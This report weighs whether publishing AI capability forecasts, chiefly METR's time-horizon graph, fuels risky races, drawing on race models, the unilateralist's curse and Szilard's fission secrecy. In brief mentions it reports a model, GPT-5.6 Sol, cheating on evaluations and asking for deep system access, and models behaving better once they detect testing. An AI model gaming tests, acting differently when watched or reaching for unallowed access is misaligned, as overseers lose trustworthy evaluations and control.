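Christiano was sympathetic to estimates anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days instead of half a day, which would put the result anywhere from −1 to +0.8. He tentatively guessed that better agents were good on balance, but he strongly discouraged anyone from trying to improve safety by speeding up their development.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed about agents. He expected developers to train them end to end with reinforcement learning in complex environments, which would produce systems that are hard to inspect and among the hardest to make safe. He still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall.

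Habryka seems to have predicted the training method better, since reinforcement learning is now a large part of how developers build agents. Christiano was right that models would benefit greatly from writing out their reasoning, but developers got much of that benefit through reinforcement learning, so his safety argument for agents is weaker than it was in 2023.

Another commenter was also unsure about agents, but thought the benefits of understanding were enough to justify sharing a lot. Christiano agreed that either claim was sufficient without the other, but the two are not fully independent. He guessed that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration, and he put the harm that low partly because early investment would make later growth harder. If that adjustment halved his estimate of the harm, removing it would lower the ratio to between 2.5 and 5. The benefits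 would still outweigh the harm if his guess about the benefits is roughly right, though he admitted that they are hard to quantify.

One participant worried that laboratories would compete for the best results on ARC Evals' tests, and suggested publishing only the best performance on each task. ARC Evals had just done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task, which made it hard to compare models. METR gave up most of this protection with the time-horizon graph, which plots each model by name.

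### "Measuring is not enough anymore"

In June 2026 an unnamed evaluator who had contributed a task to METR's suite published *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore*, an essay about whose decisions the graph informs. AI safety researchers use the graph to plan their work, as the author did. But the author thinks the most influential pieces that cite the graph emphasize safety no more than other writing about frontier AI does.

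The author's main example comes from Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia. In January 2026 they wrote that if there was "one exponential curve to bet on", it was the performance of agents on long tasks, citing METR's measurements. They used the seven-month doubling time to predict that agents would reliably do a day of expert work by 2028, a year of it by 2034 and a century of it by 2037.

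The dates are roughly what a seven-month doubling time gives, but "reliably" is a much stronger claim than METR's results support, since they use a 50% success rate. Under METR's curve with b equal to 1, a model with a time horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person 20 hours or less. That figure is a guess, because METR says it would need about 300 varied tasks of each length to measure 99% reliability. METR warned in January that speculation about horizons of months or years is "fraught". All its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects of that length involve working with other people.

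The essay argues that the graph has probably increased venture funding, since venture capitalists tend to follow one another and Sequoia is the most famous of them. That is plausible, and *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar guess from anecdotes, though its author admits to never having been in a boardroom. But Sequoia had invested in OpenAI years before METR drew the graph, and the Sequoia article shows only that the graph helped investors make their case, not that it changed their minds. As with the money that followed Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay, it is hard to separate a forecast's effect from enthusiasm that investors already had.

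Press coverage was more mixed. Kevin Roose wrote in The New York Times that "techno-optimists" had used the graph to claim that AGI was close, while people worried about AI safety had used it as evidence of approaching disaster. An Atlantic article on whether AI is a financial bubble used the graph as evidence that it isn't. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon called the graph "a load bearing institution" for the world's stock markets, presumably as a joke, but the essay's author counts the remark as a sign of the graph's influence.

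The author concludes from these examples that the graph is more useful to AI companies, investors and suppliers than to the public. The author argues that people who use AI every day already have a fair idea of what it can do, so they learn little from the graph. But venture capitalists use AI every day too, and daily use doesn't show how fast the length of tasks AI can complete has been growing. That may be as new to a voter as to an investor, though the investor can act on it sooner. The author accepts that governments also seem to learn from the graph, and calls this the best argument on the other side.

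### The comparison with Moore's law

METR and others have likened the time-horizon trend to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The essay's author thinks the comparison is accurate and finds it alarming. Gordon Moore, who ran a semiconductor company, described his law in 2000 as "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company feared falling behind and invested enough to keep up with the curve. If AI companies treat METR's curve the same way, the graph partly causes the progress it records.

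A commenter on *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* replied that trends in AI are closer to laws of physics, since scaling laws don't depend on anyone's will. This is only partly right, because people decide how much compute to buy, and they can respond to a published curve when they do.

The commenter also pointed out that the graph came out too late to have influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet or any earlier model. It therefore can't have affected the first six years of the trend. Horizons grew faster after the graph appeared, as they would if it had encouraged developers. But OpenAI had introduced o1, which was trained in a new way, six months earlier, so the faster growth is weak evidence that the graph sped up progress.

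Moore's law helped chip companies partly because they could plan around it. Makers of lithography machines knew roughly when their customers would need the next generation and could have it ready. Time horizons are much harder to plan around, because nobody can tell a supplier which parts a model with a 32-hour horizon will need. A forecast of training compute translates directly into chips and electricity, so in this respect Epoch AI's compute trends look more like Moore's law than METR's graph does.

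The author proposes that organisations like METR do more work that favours a particular direction for AI. One example is METR's research on monitoring, which tests whether one model can catch an AI agent pursuing a second task alongside its assigned one. Companies competing for the best results on such a test would make their systems easier to supervise, whereas competing for longer time horizons makes systems more capable whether or not anyone knows how to control them. This seems to be the strongest part of the criticism, because it holds even if the graph has never affected investment.

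The commenter answered that METR does give opinions based on the graph. For example, when METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1, it extrapolated time horizons aggressively over the next six months and concluded that, if the trend held, further development would pose low risk from the threats it had considered. The commenter added that GPT-5.6 Sol later cheated so much that METR could not determine its time horizon and asked for deep access to internal systems.

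### Has the graph mainly driven investment?

In a separate forum discussion, someone who found the graph helpful called it close to the last benchmark that laboratories should be optimising, and asked what METR had said about the risk. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has voiced a similar worry about evaluations. A METR researcher replied to the forum post in a personal capacity that the project was "still highly net positive". The researcher argued that AI companies already believe in recursive self-improvement and openly aim for it, while the public doesn't know that it could be technically feasible within a few years, and that METR tells the public what the companies already think.

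Some evidence supports this. In *The most important graph in AI right now*, a 2025 podcast with METR's founder Beth Barnes, the introduction describes Silicon Valley as "abuzz with these numbers" and policymakers as largely unaware of them. The graph has since reached at least one senior politician indirectly, because Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, which used the time-horizon trend in its forecasts. Still, if Silicon Valley heard first, people there had time to speed up AI development before policymakers could respond.

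The METR researcher also described three things that would happen if investment in self-improving AI were the graph's main effect, and each can be used to test whether it is. Companies would ask METR how to make their models better agents. Business customers would choose suppliers by time horizon. Leaked or public company roadmaps would include targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter.

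Only METR and the companies can say whether companies ask METR for advice on performance, and neither seems to have reported any such requests. METR's account of its work from December 2025 to February 2026 covers monitoring, developer productivity and how AI systems tend to behave, but doesn't mention advising companies on performance. METR has published research on how scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and take actions, affect time horizons. A company could read that research without contacting METR, so an absence of requests would be modest evidence at best.

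No public business contract seems to depend on a time horizon. That isn't surprising, because a customer who wants to hand over work needs to know how often the model fails, and METR says some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Investors could rely on the graph even if customers ignored it, so checking contracts would miss the effect that Sequoia's article suggests.

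No developer appears to have published a target for its METR score, and no leaked target is widely known. METR still reported a horizon of at least 16 hours in the second quarter of 2026. Progress that fast evidently doesn't require a public target, though a private one could have existed. A company might also adopt the idea of measuring ability in human working time without using METR's tasks, and outsiders would find that influence hard to trace.

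A laboratory employee who joined the discussion said that outsiders exaggerate how much developers care about benchmarks. Frontier developers have hundreds of millions of users, most of whom don't know or care about test scores. The employee acknowledged that the company had reasons to care about long tasks and AI research tasks, but said those reasons had nothing to do with METR's benchmark. This is one person's account, and few companies would admit to chasing an outside benchmark, but it is believable because a company that sells coding agents would want them to handle longer jobs even if METR had never published its graph.

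The three tests give no sign that the graph mainly drives investment, but they were designed to detect a large effect on developers and customers. A smaller effect on investors could still outweigh the graph's benefits, and detecting it would need a different test. An economist could check whether the shares of chip and data-centre companies rise when METR publishes a model's time horizon, though nobody seems to have tried this. METR sometimes publishes the measurement weeks after the model's release, when a rise would be hard to attribute to the launch.

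The METR researcher also argued that the graph was unlikely to push AI past a near-term danger threshold, because more agentic models had misbehaved slightly less than expected. That argument is weaker now if GPT-5.6 Sol cheated as much as the commenter says. METR also reports that models typically detect when someone is testing them and behave better as a result, which makes low rates of misbehaviour in tests less reassuring.

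### What METR does to limit the hype

METR made several choices to discourage a race. It did not publish a leaderboard or colour the points by company, and it discussed risks in several parts of the original paper. It has since added caveats and follow-up studies. It also keeps many tasks private, though mainly to stop developers from training on them. The METR researcher considered stronger measures, such as publishing numbers less often, seeking less publicity or making a worse benchmark, but found none of them appealing at the time.

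These choices probably have a small effect. Each point on the graph is labeled with a model's name, so in a few minutes a journalist could look up which company made each model and produce the leaderboard that METR left out. The caveats may do more good because they address specific mistakes, such as Sequoia's use of "reliably", but readers who want a simple number can skip them. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) shows how quickly even an expert's forecasts can become outdated. Its author, who now works at METR, made forecasts for 2026 in mid-January, and a month later those for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

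METR now needs much longer tasks to keep measuring the best models, and these could be more hazardous to publish than the graph. Any task that can be graded automatically can also be used to train models through reinforcement learning. METR notes that to avoid overestimating real-world ability, it would have to build more realistic environments than developers use. Developers would value a set of realistic week-long tasks as training material, so METR would have good reason to keep the tasks private and publish only the scores. If METR built no such tasks, developers could keep testing their models on long tasks internally, and outsiders would know less about the models than they did in 2025.

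## Race models: when revealing capabilities adds to risk

METR's graph lets developers compare their AI systems with their rivals'. That knowledge could make them more or less careful, and researchers have built mathematical models of technology races to work out which. In these models, publishing information can do harm without bringing powerful AI any closer, because it changes how many precautions developers give up to win.

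### The original model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, which it cannot change, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

x − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions do not affect the risk.

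Two other numbers describe the race:

- µ is the highest capability a team can have. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. When µ is large, cutting corners usually gains a team little compared with the differences in capability.
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

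A team that gives up some safety is more likely to win, but its victory is worth less because disaster is more likely. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. They consider three cases, all with a maximum safety level of 1.

With no information, teams don't even know their own capability, and all of them choose s = µ/(en). Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

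With private information, each team knows only its own capability and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). More capable teams are more careful because they expect to win anyway.

With public information, every team knows every other team's capability, and the winner's safety is s = Δ/e, where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the second team. At e = 1, for example, the second team gains nothing from a rival's success, so it would drop all its precautions if that let it win. Its score would then equal its capability, and the leader could stay ahead only by keeping its safety level no higher than its advantage in capability.

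### An example with two teams

Suppose two teams are racing, with e = 1 and µ = 3. With no information, both choose complete safety and there is no risk. With private information, each team sets its safety level s to half its capability x, so any team with a capability of 2 or more is completely safe. With public information, the winner's safety level equals its lead in capability over the other team.

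Suppose the teams' capabilities are 2.6 and 2.4. If each team knows only its own capability, both are completely safe. If they learn how close they are, the winner's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Now suppose their capabilities are 1.2 and 0.2. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team can see that its rival is far behind, and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

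Revealing capabilities therefore helps some pairs and harms others. Averaged over all possible pairs, the chance of disaster is 4/27 (about 15%) with private information and 8/27 (about 30%) with public information. Private information creates risk only when both teams have a capability below 2, which happens 44% of the time. Public information creates risk whenever the teams are within 1 of each other, which happens 56% of the time, and the average risk in those cases is also higher.

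The table applies the paper's formulas to some other races.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Highest capability (µ) | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

As µ grows, private information becomes safe much faster than public information, because it is rarer for two teams both to be weak than to be close in capability.

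The third row is an exception to the paper's main claim that danger increases as teams know more. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that public information is safer than private when enmity is low and the range of capabilities is small. In the five-team race, information makes only a modest difference to a risk that is already high.

### Decisive races

In this model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, drops that assumption. Its 2022 draft argues that success in AI could come from more computing power or from better algorithms, and that nobody can be sure which investments will work. A team that is slightly behind might therefore win by luck.

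The revised model has two competitors. If one leads by d in its score, its chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m·d))

where exp is the exponential function and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. As m grows, small leads matter more, and when m is infinite the result is the same as in the 2013 model.

For example, if two teams are equally capable but one keeps every precaution and the other abandons them all, the reckless team leads by 1. It wins 73% of the time when m is 1, 88% when m is 2 and 99.8% when m is 6.

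The published version of *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes two opposing effects of revealing capabilities. Rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut precautions to get ahead. Which effect is larger depends on the parameter m. With the parameter µ at 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6, and safer when m is below that. Having no information is never more dangerous than having private information.

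Luck has a particularly strong effect on rivals who know they are evenly matched. In a decisive race, each of them can gain a great deal from a small cut in safety, and luck makes that cut less worthwhile. A weak team that doesn't know where its rival stands has less reason to change its behaviour in response to luck, because it wasn't relying on a narrow lead.

But an average over all pairs can hide what happens to closely matched ones. For two equally capable teams that know they are equal, the model's payoffs give a simple result:

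s = 2 / (m·e)

again with a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, they are completely safe as long as m is no more than about 2.2. At m = 6, where public and private information are equally dangerous on average, their safety is only 0.37, which means a 63% chance of disaster. A regulator could follow the published result, reveal capabilities in a moderately decisive race and still see level rivals take terrible risks.

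In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that top AI laboratories regularly published their capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, which they say contradicts the 2013 model's predictions. This is weak evidence against the model, because it predicts some precautions whenever the leader has an advantage, and nobody knows how much the laboratories would have spent on safety if they had published less. They also warn against relying too strongly on any one model, including their own.

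### Missiles and satellites

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects with Cold War examples. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented much of the build-up.

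The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, had the opposite effect. It proved that the Soviet Union was ahead in a close race, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite project he had not been rushing to finish. The United States launched its own satellite four months later.

The two cases show that both reactions are possible, but not how common they are, since the researchers chose them to illustrate the model. The missile case also fits the model awkwardly, because American leaders thought they were far behind and raced anyway, whereas in the model, a team that knows it is far behind gives up. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain this by saying that the Soviet claims were never backed up, so the Americans were in effect guessing. That is reasonable, but it means the benefit of openness depends on rivals believing what they are told.

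### When the loser's safety matters too

The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this with a safety-sharing parameter, γ (gamma), which is the winner's share of responsibility for overall safety:

overall safety = γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety

At γ = 1 only the winner matters, and at γ = 0.5 both matter equally. If the winner's safety is 0.8 and the loser's is 0.2, overall safety is 0.8 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

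Sharing responsibility makes the race more dangerous in all three information cases, partly because losers tend to be weaker teams that have taken fewer precautions. Teams also have less incentive to be careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, much as a country gets only part of the benefit of cutting its carbon emissions. At an enmity of 0.9, moving from γ = 1 to γ = 0.5 reduces the safety level that two equal and fully informed rivals choose by 45%, unless they were so cautious to begin with that they still choose the maximum level of 1.

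### What the models imply for forecasts

Both models are about what teams know of each other's current capabilities. Readers of a timeline forecast, such as a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, don't learn from it which company is ahead, so the models' comparison between private and public information doesn't apply.

A timeline could still make a race more dangerous by changing people's beliefs about how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states expecting rapid progress probably also believe m is high, and warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could add to the risk. Their example is again the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and the country was spending heavily and taking more risks. But it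 was also at war by then, which could explain the change even if the forecasts had no effect.

Fast progress does not necessarily mean that extra effort is decisive, though. A forecaster can be confident that somebody will build AGI by 2030 and have no idea whether a 10% larger effort would determine who does it. Scaling laws are more closely related to m, since developers can use them to estimate how much improvement to expect from extra compute. In the model, if two equal rivals with an enmity of 0.9 start to believe that m is 6 instead of 2, their chance of disaster rises from zero to 63%, even though neither has learned anything about the other. Real scaling laws would have a smaller effect if algorithms and luck still decide much of the race.

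A trend graph contains information about rivals as well as timing. In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir analyse innovation contests in which one competitor's progress shows others that a project is feasible but may discourage those who are behind. METR's graph can have both effects, because readers can estimate from its slope when models will manage longer tasks and infer from its named points who is ahead.

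METR's graph is too imprecise to make rivals as fully informed as those in the race models. Its confidence intervals are so wide that a competitor could not tell from the graph alone whether it was slightly ahead or slightly behind. Developers can also test each other's released AI models. They are much less certain about a rival's unreleased ones, so a publication that revealed those capabilities would come closer to the change in information that the race models describe.

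### Assumptions and today's developers

The leading developers are closely matched, at least in their released models, so disclosure's potential to increase risk is more relevant to them than its potential to reduce it. However, several of the race models' assumptions fit these developers poorly.

| Assumption | Why it matters | Fit with today's leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions cost speed | Otherwise nobody would cut them | Mostly sound, though some safety work also makes products more reliable |
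| A disaster harms every team equally | Gives every team some reason for caution | Sound for the worst disasters, but not for an accident that mainly hurts one company |
| The highest score always wins (2013 model) | Makes a tiny lead worth a large risk | Poor, because research involves luck |
| Only the winner's safety counts (2013 model) | Leaves out the temptation to rely on others | Poor, since a second-placed company's AI can also do harm |
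| One winner takes the prize | Supports high enmity | Doubtful while several companies sell similar models |
| Capabilities are independent of each other | Makes large gaps common | Poor, because developers share published methods and suppliers |
| Teams choose their safety level once | Prevents them from responding to each other | Poor |
| Capability is fixed | Leaves out new investment | Poor |

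The size of the winner's advantage makes a large difference. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats it as a variable and uses the same kind of winning formula to study a moratorium on superintelligence. If second place is nearly as profitable as first, enmity is low. In the formula for equal rivals, an enmity of 0.2 allows complete safety up to m = 10. Companies that expect the first AGI to give its owner lasting dominance would behave very differently from companies that expect to share a market.

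When developers can respond to each other, openness has a benefit that the one-choice models leave out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that secretly races for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if they detect such cheating quickly enough. When the risk is low, they race however transparent they are, and when it is high enough, they hold back even if detection is slow. But faster detection doesn't always help. In an earlier model, presented in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that when firms only partly trust each other, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

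People may also react differently from the teams in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round they chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind, which doesn't fit the idea that teams become more careful when they are behind. But this second result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis, and the analysis was exploratory, done after the preregistered hypotheses had failed. The experiment also did not vary what participants knew about each other,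 so it can't show whether secrecy would have made them safer.

Treating capability as fixed is the most serious limitation for judging forecasts, since the main worry about forecasts is that they attract money. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that such races are too brief for states to increase their budgets much, but this argument is hard to apply to companies whose compute has grown about fivefold a year. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) allows resources to vary. In its model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can make disaster more or less likely, depending on the size of the market. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk.

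A chart could therefore calm the existing developers and still increase the danger if it led an investor to fund a new one. In the 2013 model with e = 1 and µ = 3, going from two teams to five raises the risk under public information from 30% to 54%. Hiding capabilities again would lower it only to 50%.

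## The unilateralist's curse in decisions to publish

In a race model, each team prefers to win, but a decision to publish can go wrong even among people who all want the same outcome. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. Soon the details are widely known.

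The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for well-meaning groups to take harmful actions too often when any member can act alone, because the most optimistic member effectively decides for everyone. Several forecasting teams that had found the same hazardous result would face this problem, since any one of them could publish it.

### How the model works

In the model, N groups are each deciding whether to publish. The true value of publishing to the world is V, which is positive if publication would do more good than harm. Nobody knows V, so each group makes an estimate equal to V plus a random error, independent of the others' errors. A group publishes if its estimate is above zero. If p is the probability that one group publishes, the probability that at least one of them does is

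P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose that V is −1, so publication would be harmful, and that the errors follow a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1). A group publishes only if its error is above 1, which has a probability of 0.16. The probability that at least one group publishes is 1 − 0.84^5, or 0.58, for five groups and 0.82 for ten.

None of these groups is selfish or biased, and the average of their estimates is probably close to the truth. But publication depends on the highest estimate, which tends to rise with the number of groups. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

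People seem to behave roughly as the model predicts. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, policymakers and doctors. Participants usually acted alone too often, even when others might have known more. But they disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which made them more cautious when few people could act and the stakes were high. A handful of forecasting groups with an alarming finding might therefore be less reckless than the model predicts.

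### Remedies and their costs

Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone in this position should become less likely to act alone, by just enough to remove the group's bias. They describe several ways to do this. The table applies some of them to the five groups and adds a rule that gives every group a veto.

| Rule for the five groups | Chance of publishing if V is −1 | Chance of not publishing if V is +1 |
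|---|---:|---:|
| Each follows its own estimate | 58% | 0.01% |
| One chosen group decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Each publishes only if its estimate exceeds 0.83 | 16% | 1.5% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| All share their estimates and use the average | 1% | 1% |
| Any group can veto | 0.01% | 58% |

Sharing estimates works best here because it uses everyone's information. In practice, the groups may not know who the others are, and they may still disagree after a long discussion. Telling the others about a hazardous result also spreads it, and whether to spread it may be what they are trying to decide.

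A majority vote is nearly as good, but someone has to decide who votes. A vote among only the groups able to publish leaves out everyone the publication would affect, as well as groups that never did the research because they thought it harmful. A group that intends to publish regardless of the vote arguably shouldn't have one. If the groups can't hold a real vote, each can imagine one and publish only if it expects a majority to approve. This works less well if people overestimate how many others agree with them.

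The third remedy, a higher threshold, requires no communication. With a threshold of 0.83, a group publishes wrongly only if its error is above 1.83, which has a probability of 0.034. The probability that at least one of five groups publishes wrongly is then back to 0.16. Ten groups would need a threshold of about 1.12. These figures assume that V is −1, which the groups don't know. If V follows a standard normal distribution, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for two groups and 1 for four. A group using this remedy has to guess how many others could publish and how large their errors are.

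A group can also become more cautious by recognizing that its choice matters only if nobody else publishes, as the forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out. Suppose a paper is initially equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and three groups each have a 75% chance of judging correctly which it is. One group judges it beneficial. If the other two would publish whenever they agreed, the first group's decision matters only when both disagree. In that case, the paper has only a 25% chance of being beneficial, so the first group should not publish it.

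But if every group reasons this way, they all stay silent whatever they think, and their silence is no longer evidence against the paper. The post's solution is for each group that likes the paper to publish it with only some probability, about 15% when there are 15 groups. The chance that somebody publishes a harmful paper then falls from 99% to 43%, but there is an 18% chance that nobody publishes a beneficial one. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, so even perfectly rational groups would do much better to talk to each other.

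### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

In January 1939 Leo Szilard learned that uranium atoms could split. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, the result would be a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was working on fission, that physicists in New York were discussing whether to withhold results on this subject. He said he would cable if they decided anything. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that no cable came for weeks, so the French team assumed the physicists had dropped the idea. In March the team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

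Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had replied "Nuts!" when Szilard first suggested secrecy. By mid-March both men had helped detect the neutrons in experiments at Columbia, and Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi again. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and arranged for the journal *Physical Review* to delay their papers. This was the voting remedy, and it worked as long as the decision stayed within one small group. When Fermi learned of the French paper, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the crucial number of neutrons released by each fission.

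On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support.

In the correspondence between Joliot and Szilard, the French team called the proposal very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported on neutron research in Washington. Szilard cabled back that the Washington work concerned a much rarer and harmless kind of neutron emission. The French decided to publish anyway. In a letter that April, Joliot-Curie accepted an agreement in principle but said it would have to cover every laboratory likely to study the question.

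The model explains part of this. The French were as alarmed by Hitler as Szilard was, but they expected nuclear power long before a bomb, so they put a higher value on publishing. However, Weart reports that they also feared losing both credit for their discoveries and the money they would need to develop nuclear power. The model leaves out those motives because it assumes that actors care only about the common good.

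The French also believed that scientists everywhere were working on the problem, although only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment when they first detected the neutrons. In the model, each group should be more cautious when there are more groups. The French instead reasoned that someone else would publish if they didn't. This makes sense if the others are unlikely to hold back. If one of the five groups in the example stays silent and the other four follow their own estimates, the chance of a harmful publication falls only from 58% to 50%.

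About a month after the March paper, the German physicist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to their country's War Office about the latest developments in nuclear physics. Szilard's campaign had failed to keep the first results from Germany, but physicists withheld later and more important ones. By spring 1940, the unpublished findings included that carbon would work in a reactor and that reactors could make plutonium. According to APS News (2024), the editors of *Physical Review* withheld research relevant to the bomb until 1946. Nearly all important American physics papers went through that journal, so a few editors could make decisions that many physicists would otherwise have made separately. The absence of papers alerted Georgii Flerov in the Soviet Union, but he learned much less from it than he would have from the papers themselves.

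### How well the model fits AI trend research

Forecasters often work from public data, so a group that withholds a chart may delay its publication by only a few weeks. The commentary that Nonlinear summarises advises against publishing hazardous information just to get ahead of someone more reckless, except in the rare case that disclosure is known to be imminent. That exception may usually apply to simple plots of published benchmark scores.

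Combining public data can still reveal something new. In 1979 the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it, although the four governments thought to know the secret had each kept it. A forecaster who combines scattered clues about an unannounced training method could disclose a secret in the same way. The curse is a more serious concern in such cases, because several groups might work out the same thing and none of them could take it back once it was published.

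The model also assumes that the groups make independent mistakes, but AI forecasters read each other's work and use many of the same figures. *AI 2027* drew on METR's time-horizon trend, for example. If the groups all overestimate the value of publishing for the same reason, having more of them adds less risk than it would if their mistakes were independent. The table shows the chance that at least one group publishes when V is −1 and the groups' errors are correlated.

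| Correlation between errors | One group | Five groups | Ten groups |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 16% | 58% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 51% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 41% | 54% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Nobody seems to have measured how correlated forecasters' judgements about publication are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for the correlation between people's errors in ordinary forecasts. It found an average of 0.77 among three language models that answered the same 568 questions. If forecasting groups ask similar models whether a result is safe to publish, their mistakes could become more alike.

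Correlated errors also weaken the remedies. At a correlation of 0.5, five groups that average their estimates wrongly publish about 10% of the time, compared with 1% when their errors are independent. Unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence when errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5, all 14 were wrong on about one question in 70, whereas with independent errors this would happen on about one in 20 million.

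A threshold meant for independent groups can also be far too strict for groups that think alike. If all five groups make exactly the same error, they fail to publish a result worth +1 about 43% of the time with a threshold of 0.83, compared with 16% of the time without one.

The model assumes that once one group publishes, it doesn't matter whether anyone else does. This fits a secret such as a training recipe well, but it fits an attention hazard less well, because a fifth optimistic timeline may attract some attention that the first four did not. If each forecast adds its own harm or benefit, a group has to judge only what its own forecast would add, and similar decisions by other groups are no longer a special reason to hold back.

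The curse therefore applies most strongly to a new technical insight that a few groups hold privately, and much less to another chart of public data. It hardly applies to a measurement that only one organisation can make, such as a model's score on METR's private tasks, although that organisation can still misjudge the effect of publishing it.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but argues that existing institutions often make up for individual mistakes. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch such problems. He thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, poorly regulated areas and small risks of disaster, and that future AI combines all three. Critics can correct a bad forecast after it is published, but by then an investor may already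 have acted on it.

### When one reader can block publication

Rules against acting alone can create the opposite problem. If a useful publication requires everyone's approval, the most pessimistic person can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* applies the point to publishing, where a reviewer who can censor a post alone is also acting unilaterally, even if every other reviewer thinks the post is fine.

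In the example, five reviewers who each have a veto block a publication worth +1 with probability 0.58. Joliot-Curie's condition had a similar weakness, because requiring every laboratory to join the agreement would have let any one of them prevent it.

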